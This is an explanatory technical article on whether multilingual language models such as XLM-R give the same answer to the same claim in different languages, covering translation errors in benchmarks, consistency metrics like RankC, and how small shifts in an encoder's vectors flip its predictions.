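# Cross-lingual prediction consistency: whether multilingual language models give the same answer to the same claim in every language

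## Multilingual models and what agreement across languages means

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that works with text in many languages. Such a model can judge a claim true in English but judge its Japanese translation false. Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to inputs that have the same meaning in different languages. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every language is perfectly consistent, so anyone who measures consistency also has to check accuracy.

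The problem has become more practical now that people ask chatbots about the news. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 48 markets in which 10% of adults used an AI chatbot for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 16% of people under 35 did. One model may serve all of those markets, but someone who asks it about a rumour in Arabic sees only the Arabic answer and can't tell from it whether the English answer would be different.

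### How a multilingual encoder works

This research studies two kinds of model. A multilingual encoder turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and a small added classifier predicts a label from that vector. A generative model, the kind behind chatbots, answers by producing text. The encoder is easier to understand, and much of the work on training for consistency uses it.

The standard example is XLM-R, which Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues at Facebook AI built in 2019 and described that year in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. XLM-R uses one vocabulary of 250,000 subwords for all its languages. Subwords are common words, plus fragments that the model can combine into rarer ones. A program called SentencePiece splits raw text directly into subwords, so the model needs no special tool for a language like Japanese, which puts no spaces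 between words.

Pre-training is a long fill-in-the-blank exercise. The training program hides some of the pieces in a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary for each gap. The program then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the hidden piece. Knowing grammar helps a model complete "Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in ___", but a model that has also learned some geography will do better. The text needs no labels, so the training set can be enormous.

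XLM-R was trained on more than two terabytes of filtered web text in 100 languages, divided very unevenly, with about 301 gigabytes of English, 69 of Japanese, 5.7 of Urdu and 1.6 of Swahili. To keep English from dominating, Conneau and colleagues sampled each language in proportion to its amount of text raised to the power 0.3. English has about 188 times as much text as Swahili, and 188 to the power 0.3 is just under 5. If gigabytes are a fair stand-in for the number of sentences, the model saw English only about five times as often as Swahili.

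The base version of XLM-R has 12 layers, 270 million weights and vectors of 768 numbers, while the large version has 24 layers, 550 million weights and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Size matters because each added language leaves less capacity for the others. Conneau and colleagues named this the curse of multilinguality. When they increased the number of languages from 7 to 100 in a test model of fixed size, its average accuracy on a language-understanding test fell from 71.8% to 67.7%.

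Conneau and colleagues trained XLM-R without translated pairs. An earlier model, XLM, had a variant that learned from sentences paired with their translations, but the team found that longer training on ordinary single-language text did about as well. So XLM-R's pre-training doesn't directly require an English sentence and its Japanese translation to have similar vectors. The vectors are still largely similar, which makes the model useful across languages, but they don't match closely.

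### One claim in English and in Japanese

*XFEVER* (Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2023), a dataset of claims in six languages, treats fact-checking as a classification task. The model is given a claim joined to a sentence of evidence and assigns one of three labels, *supported*, *refuted* or *not enough information*. For example, the claim "Roman Atwood is a content creator" comes with evidence that he is best known for his vlogs, in which he posts daily updates about his life, so the right label is *supported*. The model can assign this label by comparing the two sentences, without any prior information about Atwood.

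The encoder turns the pair into a vector, and the classifier turns the vector into three scores, one per label. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_k$ is the score for label $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the system scores the English pair 2 for *supported*, 1 for *refuted* and 0 for *not enough information*. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the system answers *supported*.

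Now the Japanese translation goes through the same network with the same weights. Different subwords enter, so a somewhat different vector comes out. If the scores this time are 1, 0 and 1.5, the probabilities are 33%, 12% and 55%, and the answer is *not enough information*. The evidence has not changed, but the verdict has. (In this case the evidence has in fact changed a little. The machine translation in the dataset renders "vlogs" with the Japanese word for "blog". The label survives, since a daily blogger creates content too, but one can see how a less lucky slip would break it.)

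### Fine-tuning, with and without translations

The added classifier starts with random weights, so its scores are meaningless at first. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the encoder and the classifier together, using labelled examples of one task, until the correct labels get high probabilities.

Labelled examples are plentiful in English but scarce in most other languages. The simplest workaround is zero-shot transfer, where the developer fine-tunes the model on English examples only and then uses it in every other language, relying on the encoder to give translations similar representations to their originals. In translate-train, the developer first machine-translates the English examples into the other languages, gives each translation the same label as its original, and trains the model on all of the examples.

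The usual benchmark is XNLI (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), for which professionals translated 7,500 English sentence pairs into 14 other languages. For each pair, a model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. With zero-shot transfer, the large XLM-R got 89.1% right in English, 73.9% in Swahili and 80.9% on average over the 15 languages. Translate-train raised the average to 83.6% and Swahili to 78.0%, while English stayed at 89.1%.

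Instead of using a multilingual model, a system could translate every input into English and use a good English model. This works tolerably well, but the system has to run a translator on every query. In the XLM-R paper, an English-only model called RoBERTa averaged 77.8% this way, about three points below XLM-R applied directly to each language.

Neither zero-shot transfer nor ordinary translate-train compares the two answers. As Zheng, Dong and colleagues point out in *Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning* (2021), fine-tuning on translated data still treats each example separately. Training pushes the model towards the label for the English example and, at another point, towards the label for the Japanese one, but no term in the training objective penalizes a difference between the two predictions. Adding such a term is the main remedy that researchers have tried on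 encoders.

A generative model needs no added classifier. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it scores every token in its vocabulary. Ahmad and colleagues ask the model for a one-word verdict and subtract the score of the token FALSE from the score of the token TRUE. The higher the result, the more strongly the model favours "true". In the Roman Atwood example, the encoder only has to relate two sentences. Ahmad and colleagues' claims come without evidence, so the model must also recall the fact, and its English and Arabic answers can differ for more reasons.

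### Does a translation keep its label?

All of this assumes that "facts are facts regardless of languages", as Chang and colleagues put it. If a translation neither drops nor changes anything, evidence that refutes a claim in English also refutes it in Japanese. Under this assumption, researchers can copy labels to translated examples, as they do in translate-train and most test sets, and can treat a difference between a model's answers in two languages as a fault.

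Agreement across languages can fail because the translation is bad. The XNLI team checked for this. In one item, the English "standing" entailed "upright", but the Chinese translation changed "upright" to "sitting upright", which turned the entailment into a contradiction. Such cases were hard to find. When two bilingual annotators relabelled 100 examples in each language, they recovered the original label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French, and the team concluded that translation had done little harm.

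Translated examples keep their original labels less often in Hindi and Urdu than in French. In *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) had native speakers relabel 200 examples per language. The new labels matched the old ones 90.5% of the time in English, 66.5% in Hindi and 60% in Urdu. In one example, the Urdu translator took the "pretty" in "a pretty scary day" to mean beautiful, so the Urdu premise described a lovely day. The hypothesis called the day relaxing, which contradicts the English premise but not the Urdu one.

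A model that interprets both versions of that item correctly will give two different answers, which will lower its consistency score.

Some of the measured gap between languages may come from bad translations. Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on English, where it scored 89.3%, and tested it on two sets of translations into the 14 other languages. It averaged 79.9% on the official human translations and 83.6% on new translations from Google Translate, with Urdu rising from 74.0% to 81.8%. This suggests that roughly two fifths of the gap comes from the test set rather than the model. I would treat this as an upper estimate if machine translations, being more literal, are also easier to classify.

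Newer benchmarks also contain translation errors. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, examined machine-translated tests in European languages. In one French item, the English answer "Wrong", a moral judgement, had become "Faux", a factual one. In a Slovenian arithmetic problem, feet had become metres, which changed the solution. Across the data, accuracy was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower on items with a translation error, after controlling for whether the model could solve the English original. This estimate relies on language models to detect the errors, and the best of them agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were (an F1 score of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement).

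The premise can also fail when the translation is flawless. "You must drive on the left" is a correct answer to a question about traffic rules in Japan but a dangerous one in France. If the question does not name a country, a model might reasonably take the language as a hint about which one is meant. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) separates questions with one answer everywhere from those whose answer varies with culture. Pushing a model towards identical answers may make it worse on the second group.

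### Agreement and accuracy

If a claim is sound in both languages and has the label *supported*, four outcomes are possible when a model answers it once in each language.

| Outcome | English answer | Japanese answer | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | supported | supported | yes |
| One right | supported | not enough information | no |
| Both wrong, alike | refuted | refuted | yes |
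| Both wrong, differently | refuted | not enough information | no |

Consistency is the share of claims in the first and third rows. When the only labels are true and false, the last row is empty because two wrong answers to the same claim must match.

Accuracy figures do not determine how a model's answers divide among the rows. XLM-R's zero-shot scores of 89.1% in English and 73.9% in Swahili are compatible with agreement between the two languages on anywhere from 63.0% to 84.8% of items. Agreement would be 84.8% if the model gave the same wrong label in Swahili on every item it missed in English, and 63.0% if it never missed the same item in both languages.

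High consistency does not imply accuracy either. A classifier that answers *supported* to every claim is perfectly consistent, but on a test split evenly among three labels it is right only a third of the time. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) found a milder version of this problem when it tested mBERT (an encoder from Google that predates XLM-R) and XLM-R on reworded versions of the same question within one language. The models were highly consistent in Japanese, partly because they kept predicting the same common, wrong word. When the score also took accuracy into account, Japanese fell to among the lowest-scoring languages for both models.

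*How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026) shows that an accuracy score can hide many changed answers. Its experiment kept the Vietnamese inputs the same and changed only the language of the label descriptions, so it is related to the translated-claim test but does not replicate it. Switching the descriptions from English to Vietnamese changed 930 of a model called Quyet's answers on an inference test. Of these, 682 went from wrong to right, 151 went from right to wrong, and 97 went from one wrong label to another. Accuracy reflects only the net gain of 531 correct answers. For another model, GLiNER, 987 of 2,266 changed answers were swaps between wrong labels, which do not affect accuracy.

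### XLM-R and its successors

Encoders such as XLM-R cannot generate text, so attention moved to generative models, but encoders remain common for classification and search, where speed matters. Six years after XLM-R's release, Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) still described it in *mmBERT* as the state of the art among massively multilingual encoders. Their model, mmBERT, trained on text in more than 1,800 languages, is its most direct successor. On XTREME, a collection of multilingual tests, the base version of mmBERT averages 72.8 against 70.4 for the base XLM-R, though it is worse at identifying names (58.2 against 61.4). The comparison does not include the large XLM-R.

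Other recent encoders cover fewer languages. *EuroBERT* (2025) handles 15, and *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026) handles 35. On XTREME languages, including 16 absent from its training text, the compact *ModernELECTRA* (2026) fell far behind models that cover more languages at labelling individual words. Some developers now convert a generative model into an encoder instead of training a separate one, an approach that *NeoMME* (2026) surveys. XLM-R is still a serious candidate for new systems. In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026), the large XLM-R beat LaBSE, another multilingual encoder, by 4.4 and 2.5 points on two tests when both used the same training data and type of classifier.

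These comparisons measure accuracy. Studies of consistency have mostly tested the older encoders. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) tested the large XLM-R, and Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, tested versions of XLM-R from 0.3 billion to 10 billion weights. Ai and colleagues took an English statement, replaced only its subject with the same name in another language, and checked whether the model still completed the statement in the same way. They also tested XLM-V, a relative of XLM-R with about 900,000 subwords instead of 250,000, and found it slightly more consistent. There appears to be no published consistency test of mmBERT, so whether its better accuracy comes with better agreement across languages is an open question.

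## Measuring agreement, and how much models show

The simplest score is top-answer agreement, the share of items on which a model's first choice is the same in two languages. It needs no answer key, so it works even on claims that nobody has checked. But high agreement doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge. For example, one run-time correction, described in a later section, raised agreement by collapsing a model's answers onto a single option letter.

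Some agreement is also due to chance. A model that guessed at random would give the same answer in two languages for half of all true-or-false claims, but for only a tenth of claims with ten possible answers. So 60% agreement is little better than chance on true-or-false claims and well above chance when there are ten answers.

### RankC

Top-answer agreement compares only each language's first-ranked answer. If a model slightly prefers Apple to Microsoft in English and slightly prefers Microsoft in Spanish, its score drops as much as if it had ranked Apple last in Spanish. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* introduced RankC, a score that compares the whole ranking of candidate answers across languages.

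The model gets the same question in two languages, with the same $N$ candidate answers in translation, and its probabilities put the candidates in order. For each depth $j$, P@$j$ is the share of the top $j$ candidates that the two lists have in common. The score for one question is a weighted sum of these shares:

$$\text{consist} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \cdot P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

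RankC is the average over all questions. Each weight is about 2.7 times the next one, so the top ranks dominate. With three candidates the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which gives these scores:

| English ranking | Other ranking | P@1 | P@2 | P@3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C, B | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| A, B, C | B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| A, B, C | C, B, A | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.21 |

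Swapping the top two candidates lowers RankC far more than swapping the lower two, which has only a small effect. The drop is the same whether the model gave A and B nearly equal probability or gave A almost all of it, because RankC uses only the order. A complete reversal still scores 0.21, partly because any two lists of the same three candidates overlap fully at depth three.

A RankC percentage is easy to misread as the share of matching answers. With ten candidates, two unrelated rankings would score about 16% on average. The RankC paper treats 63% as the mark of high consistency because first place carries 63% of the weight, so two languages whose top answers always match must score at least that much. The actual minimum for such a pair is about 79%, since a shared top answer also adds to the overlap in the top two, the top three and so on. A question with different top answers can still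 score up to 37%. A RankC of 63% is therefore compatible with matching top answers on 41% to 80% of questions.

### Directional consistency

Directional consistency is the share of the items a model gets right in English that it also gets right in another language. Someone who trusts a model in English can use it to estimate how much of that competence carries over.

In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same 500 academic multiple-choice questions in seven languages. It got 446 right in English and 435 in Hindi, including 35 that it got right in only one of the two. So it got 423 right in both languages, 23 only in English and 12 only in Hindi. Directional consistency is 423 out of 446, or 94.8%, from English to Hindi and 423 out of 435, or 97.2%, from Hindi to English.

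The score depends on the direction, which is useful, but it leaves out every question the model got wrong in English. Here it excludes the 12 that the model got right in Hindi and the 42 that it missed in both languages. A model that answered very few questions correctly in English could still score 100% if it also got those few right in Hindi.

### What accuracy alone tells

Many multilingual benchmarks report only accuracy. The range of possible agreement given earlier for XLM-R in English and Swahili is one case of a general bound. Let $a$ and $b$ be a model's accuracies in two languages, and let $x$ be the share of items it gets right in both. Then the model is right only in the first language on $a - x$ of the items, only in the second on $b - x$, and wrong in both on $1 - a - b + x$. The two answers must differ where exactly one is right, and they may differ where both are wrong.

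As with XLM-R, the two extremes come from mistakes that coincide as far as they can and mistakes that overlap as little as they can. If $d$ is the share of items on which the answers differ, then

$$|a - b| \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min\bigl(1,\ (1-a) + (1-b)\bigr)$$

(With only two labels, where wrong answers always match, $d$ also can't exceed $a + b$. That matters only for a model that is wrong more often than right.)

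Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.2% in English and 87.0% in Hindi. From those accuracies alone, its answers in the two languages could differ on anywhere from 2.2% to 23.8% of the questions. It was right in only one language on 7.0% of the questions, which narrows the range to between 7.0% and 15.4%, depending on how often it gave the same wrong answer in both languages. Even the low end of that range is over three times the gap in accuracy.

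The limit that accuracy places on disagreement between languages is informative for strong models and nearly useless for weak ones. A model that is 97% accurate in each of two languages can give different answers on at most 6% of items, but if it is 35% accurate in each, its answers might differ on every item or on none.

### A test that controls for accuracy

When a question has only one correct answer, correct responses in different languages must match, so agreement tends to rise with accuracy. A method that makes a model more consistent may therefore only have helped it find more correct answers. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to check whether this has happened.

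They compared ways of prompting a model without changing its weights, such as having it work through a question in several languages and then take a vote. For each method, they sorted every pair of answers into one of three groups according to whether both answers were right, one was right or neither was. If accuracy explains everything, a new method will change the sizes of the groups but not the rate of agreement inside each group. The agreement to expect from the new method is then

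$$\sum_{s} P_{\text{old}}(\text{agree} \mid s) \cdot P_{\text{new}}(s)$$

where $s$ runs over the three groups.

Suppose that under the old method, answers agree 95% of the time when both are right, 5% when one is right and 30% when both are wrong. (The 5% isn't zero because another language model decides whether two answers match, and it sometimes counts a near miss as a match.) Suppose the new method gets both answers right on 60% of questions, one right on 20% and neither right on 20%. At the old agreement rates, the new method's answers would agree 57 + 1 + 6 = 64% of the time. If they actually agree 70% of the time, accuracy doesn't explain the other six points.

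The real figures are similar. When Diskind and colleagues asked questions directly in each language, the answers agreed 49.8% of the time. Voting across languages raised this to 74.1%, compared with the 68.1% expected from its accuracy. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came with better accuracy, and the remaining 6.0 points did not. In a regression that held the group constant, the odds of agreement were also higher under voting, by a factor of about 2.4. Letting the model reason in the question's own language raised agreement much less, to 58.5%, only 1.7 points above what its accuracy predicted.

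The test is imperfect because a better method moves the easier questions out of the group where both answers are wrong. The questions left are harder, and a model may agree with itself less (or more) on hard questions. The six points are therefore better evidence that something beyond accuracy changed than a measurement of how much it changed.

### The first measurements

*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) tested whether models give the same answer when a fill-in-the-blank statement is reworded. Its dataset, mParaRel, has pairs such as "Albert Einstein was born in ___" and "Albert Einstein is originally from ___", and covers 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace. Translation programs produced versions in 45 languages, and native speakers who reviewed 11 of the languages rejected 16% of the templates on average. A model's score is the share of pairs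 for which it gives the same answer to both wordings.

The encoder mBERT scored only 53% in English, and both mBERT and XLM-R averaged 43% over all languages. Just removing the full stop from the end of each sentence raised mBERT's score in Chinese from 46% to 51% and lowered it in Japanese from 55% to 52%.

These models are now mostly of historical interest, but the result matters for every later measurement. If a model changes its answer almost half the time when someone rephrases an English sentence, a different answer in Japanese doesn't prove that the language caused the change. A fair estimate of the effect of language would subtract the disagreement found within one language.

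A year later, the RankC study compared languages directly. Existing collections of factual questions had different questions in different languages, so the team kept only the questions that existed in every language and called the result BMLAMA. One version has 6,792 questions in 17 languages and another has 3,070 in 53, with about ten candidate answers per question. The candidates for "Steve Jobs worked for ___" include Apple, Google and Nintendo, but also Berlin and Germany, so a model can rule out some of them without knowing anything about Jobs.

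The large XLM-R had an average RankC of 32.0% over the pairs of 17 languages, and mT5-large, a Google model that both reads and generates text, had 32.3%. BLOOM-3b, a generative model with 3 billion weights, had 25.2%. These figures are low, since unrelated rankings would score around 16%. By the bounds above, a RankC of 32% means that the top answers matched on at most roughly 40% of questions.

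The study also compared five sizes of BLOOM:

| BLOOM model (weights) | Average accuracy | Average RankC |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 21.1% | 23.1% |
| 1.1 billion | 22.9% | 23.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| 3 billion | 26.0% | 25.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 27.8% | 26.3% |

RankC rose with each increase in model size, but by only 3.2 points in total for nearly 13 times as many weights, while accuracy rose by 6.7 points. The paper's summary, that larger models are more accurate but not more consistent, therefore slightly understates the effect of size on consistency.

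The paper also presents RankC as independent of accuracy, but accuracy can raise the score. Although the formula never refers to the right answer, a model that ranks that answer first in two languages gets credit for consistency. The study reports both scores for nine models, and their order is exactly the same on both. RankC therefore doesn't remove the need for a test like Diskind and colleagues'.

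### Did the model learn the fact once or many times?

BMLAMA and similar benchmarks test models on facts that appear in text in many languages. A model could have learned where Steve Jobs worked separately from English, Spanish and Japanese text. Its answers in the three languages would then match even if nothing it learned in one language were available in another. Agreement on such facts may be good for users, but it's weak evidence that the model shares knowledge between languages.

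ECLeKTic, a test set from 2025, avoids this problem by asking about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the test's 12 languages. To answer in any of the others, the model has to transfer the fact from that language. Diskind and colleagues found 38.4% accuracy on direct questions in those other languages, ranging from 47.4% in German to 29.7% in Hindi. On CLIKE, a set of facts that Wikipedia covers in all 13 of the languages tested, accuracy on direct questions was 54.8%. But a subject with only one Wikipedia article is likely to be obscure in every language, so failed transfer does not explain all of the 16-point difference.

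Some of the measured inconsistency may be due to chance in a single attempt. When the model reasoned in the question's own language on ECLeKTic, one attempt was right 44.6% of the time, but 13 attempts included at least one right answer 71.6% of the time. Diskind and colleagues used each model's default settings, which for most models add a fair amount of randomness to word choice. The same question in the same language can therefore get different answers, so using a single answer per language will make a model's knowledge look less consistent across languages than it is.

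*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tests facts specific to one language in another way. For each of 31 languages, native speakers wrote 500 questions based on popular Wikipedia pages about local subjects, such as a singer whom few people outside Sweden would know. Human translators then translated the non-English questions into English. Hupkes and Bogoychev define the mother tongue effect as accuracy on local questions in the local language minus accuracy on the same questions in English.

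The effect was positive for eight of the 11 models tested. It was 6.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.1 for GPT-4o, so these models answered questions about Swedish singers more accurately in Swedish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an effect of 24.2 points, but part of that may be due to formatting. Scoring required an exact match, and chat models often didn't follow the required answer format, especially in English. For Mixtral 8x22B the effect was −2.2 points, so English worked better even for local subjects.

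The mother tongue effect is a difference between two accuracies, so it gives only a lower limit on disagreement. The upper limit is uninformative because no model averaged above 35% on the local questions, and at that level the two sets of answers could differ on every item. Hupkes and Bogoychev report that models' responses were often inconsistent between languages, so the true rate of disagreement is probably well above the lower limit.

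*MultiLoKo* also gives a reason to be careful with translated benchmarks. Replacing local questions with translations of English ones changed some models' scores in some languages by more than 20 points. It also changed the ranking of the languages by difficulty, though it hardly changed the ranking of the models.

### Wider coverage

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *MUBENCH*, which has 3.9 million test items in 61 languages. They used GPT-4o to translate a dozen English benchmarks, including BMLAMA, then had it translate each item back into English and compare the result with the original. When they dropped a faulty or culturally awkward item from one language, they dropped it from all of them, so every language has the same questions. Human reviewers checked 2,000 items in each of 15 languages and generally rated the translations highly, though they rated Japanese and Chinese lower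 than the rest.

On BMLAMA, GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 66.9% across the languages, 6.9 points below its English score. The gap was 11.2 points on an inference test similar to XNLI and 1.6 points on a simple test of story endings. So a single accuracy gap for a model is hard to interpret without knowing the task.

Han and colleagues also measured consistency directly and found that each model has a stable pattern of which languages agree with which. They also trained six small models from scratch on English and Chinese, varying how much text appeared in both languages. More parallel text improved both accuracy and consistency, particularly when one language made up most of the training data.

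### Judging answers in 23 languages

Much stronger models show much higher agreement, at least on an easier task. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6.1, the open model Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a cheap "decision model" that outputs a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. They used 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages. Each question appeared once with its right answer and once with a wrong one, and the model had to decide whether the proposed answer was correct.

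GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time, Jev 93.4% and Qwen 85.7%. Because Liu and colleagues also report accuracy in every language, it's possible to work out how much agreement each model could have shown:

| Model | Accuracy in English | Average accuracy in the other 22 | Agreement the accuracies allow | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3–98.7% | 97.8% |
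| Jev | 93.6% | 89.4% | 83.0–95.8% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 82.5% | 72.4–92.6% | 85.7% |

If a model's mistakes in different languages were independent, its answers would agree about 94% of the time for GPT-6.1, 84% for Jev and 76% for Qwen. All three models' answers agreed across languages more often than that, so they tend to get the same questions wrong in different languages. This could be because some questions are hard, or because the model draws on the same faulty knowledge in every language.

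Agreement is well below average in some languages. Jev's verdicts matched its English ones 96.8% of the time in Albanian but 77.5% of the time in Yoruba. Across the seven languages with the least available text, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts were right in English but wrong in the other language, and only 1.4% were the reverse. Directional consistency is therefore about 89% from English to those languages and 98% in the other direction. When Jev was right in Yoruba or Burmese, it was almost always right in English too.

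An agreement score also doesn't distinguish accepting wrong answers from rejecting right ones. Most of Jev's new errors in those languages came from accepting wrong answers that it had rejected in English, while Qwen mostly rejected right answers. As a fact-checker in Yoruba, Jev would let more falsehoods through, and Qwen would cast doubt on more true claims.

These percentages are far higher than the 49.8% that Diskind and colleagues measured, but the tasks are hardly comparable. Liu and colleagues' models chose between yes and no with all the options in view, where guessing alone gives 50% agreement, while Diskind and colleagues' models had to produce a name or a date from memory. Liu and colleagues also gave the instructions in English whatever the language of the question, which removes one source of variation.

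### The same answer for different reasons

Sun and colleagues asked whether a model's explanations match across languages when its answers do. They had six models solve problems from three benchmarks in seven languages and write out their reasoning in numbered steps. The main analysis covers only cases where the answers in both languages being compared were right.

To compare two explanations, they turned each sentence into a vector with a multilingual encoder and looked for the closest match in the other explanation. They scaled the scores so that 0 means the explanations are no more alike than sentences about different questions, and 1 means they are about as alike as a sentence and its translation. Averages for the different models and benchmarks ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, so even correct explanations often differed somewhat in content.

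A cruder method, which turns each whole response into a single vector and compares the two, gave higher figures of 0.77 to 0.86, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. Bilingual readers also rated 60 pairs of explanations in English and Chinese and another 60 in English and Spanish. Their ratings had correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 with the step scores, but close to zero with the whole-response scores.

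Sun and colleagues also ran a control that most studies of agreement lack. They reworded some of the questions in English and compared the two English explanations. These were more alike than the English and foreign-language explanations for 272 of 337 questions, by an average of 0.09 on the same scale. Changing the language therefore alters the explanations more than changing the wording does, although the two English explanations were also far from identical.

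In 11,401 cases, a model gave the same answer in English and in either Chinese or Spanish, and that answer was wrong in only 225 of them, about 2%. For strong models on these benchmarks, then, agreement is a fairly good sign of correctness. That can't have been true of BLOOM, which was right about a quarter of the time. Comparing the explanations gives some help in finding the shared mistakes, since the quarter of cases with the least similar steps contained 44% of them.

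### Does size help?

The claim that larger models are no more consistent rests on BLOOM, a 2022 family of models, the largest of which had 7.1 billion weights among those tested. Later evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns gaps in accuracy between languages, which give only a minimum for how often the answers differ. Han and colleagues' results for Google's Gemma 3 models depend heavily on the task. In WinoGrande, the second test in the table, the model chooses which of two words sensibly completes a sentence, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

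| Gemma 3 model | BMLAMA: English | BMLAMA: average | Gap | WinoGrande: English | WinoGrande: average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 69.0% | 41.7% | 27.3 | 57.4% | 51.6% | 5.8 |
| 4 billion | 70.5% | 52.6% | 18.0 | 67.4% | 56.0% | 11.4 |
| 12 billion | 71.8% | 59.6% | 12.2 | 73.0% | 61.4% | 11.6 |
| 27 billion | 72.2% | 61.7% | 10.5 | 76.8% | 63.5% | 13.3 |

On BMLAMA, which has the same facts that the BLOOM comparison used, performance in English barely improved with model size, and the other languages caught up. On WinoGrande, the gap between languages was small for the smallest model because it was close to guessing in all of them, and English pulled ahead as the models grew.

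Given the models' accuracies on BMLAMA, agreement with English could be anywhere from 11% to 73% for the smallest Gemma and from 34% to 90% for the largest. Those ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the larger model is more consistent, though it very likely is. *MultiLoKo* reports evidence in the other direction. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion weights raised the accuracy of the basic Llama 3.1 model from 26.9% to 34.3%, but the mother tongue effect also grew, from 2.7 to 6.4 points. The larger model had learned more local facts, but they were not equally available in English.

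GPT-6.1's high agreement shows that large models can be consistent across languages, despite what the BLOOM results might have suggested. It doesn't show that size is the reason, because GPT-6.1 and Qwen3.8-27B also differ in their training and in how much they reason before answering. The 2023 finding is best read as a result about BLOOM. Settling whether size affects consistency would require testing several sizes of a current model family, with repeated answers in each language and a correction for accuracy.

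## Why a multilingual encoder gives different answers in different languages

A translated claim nearly always gets a slightly different vector from the English original. Whether the answer also changes depends on how far the system scored its English answer above the alternatives and on the direction of the vector's shift.

### Margins and shifts

The simplest classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant. It has separate weights for each label, so the score for label $k$ is $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is the vector. The margin is the lead of the winning label over a rival. For *supported* ($s$) over *not enough information* ($n$), it is

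$$m = (w_s - w_n)\cdot h + (b_s - b_n)$$

If the translation's vector is $h + \delta$, the margin becomes $m + (w_s - w_n)\cdot\delta$. The answer therefore flips when

$$(w_s - w_n)\cdot\delta < -m$$

In the Roman Atwood example, these two labels scored 2 and 0 in English but 1 and 1.5 in Japanese. This 2.5-point shift turned *supported*'s lead of 2 into a deficit of 0.5. Its lead over *refuted* was 1 in both languages, so the shift did not affect that comparison.

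An encoder's vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the geometry. Suppose the margin for a vector $(x, y)$ is $3x + 4y - 8$. The table compares an English text with two possible translations. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are, equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

| Text | Vector | Distance from English | Cosine similarity to English | Margin | Answer |
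|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | supported |
| Translation A | (1.3, 0.9) | 0.71 | 0.99 | −0.5 | not enough information |
| Translation B | (2.8, 0.4) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2 | supported |

Translation A is closer to the English vector by either measure, but it lies across the boundary between the labels, so the model gives a different answer. Translation B is further away, but it has moved parallel to the boundary, so its margin is unchanged. A translation with a high similarity score can therefore still get a different answer. This is less likely when the English margin is wide. If that margin had been 3, the shift to A would have reduced it to 0.5, and the answer would have stayed the same.

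*Do Multilingual Encoders Produce Language-Consistent Semantic IDs?* (2026) gives an example from product search. The E5 encoder turns each product listing into a vector, which the system converts into a sequence of codes, like a path through a branching index. With one mixture of data, a query got the same first code as the English listing 89.0% of the time when it was an English rewording, 28.3% when it was a Spanish translation and 7.7% when it was a Japanese one. A translation's vector could be close to the English one and still fall under a different first code. With another mixture, the Spanish and Japanese figures were 67.6% and 64.3%, so the rates depend heavily on the data mixture. I expect a classifier with only three labels to fail much less often.

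Part of the shift may be the same for every sentence in a language. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised encoder whose vectors have two parts. One part represents the meaning and is the same in every language, while the other represents the language and is the same for every sentence in that language. A classifier that ignores the language part will always give translations the same answer, but one that uses it will shift each label's score by its own fixed amount for every Japanese text, which can tilt all the Japanese answers towards one label.

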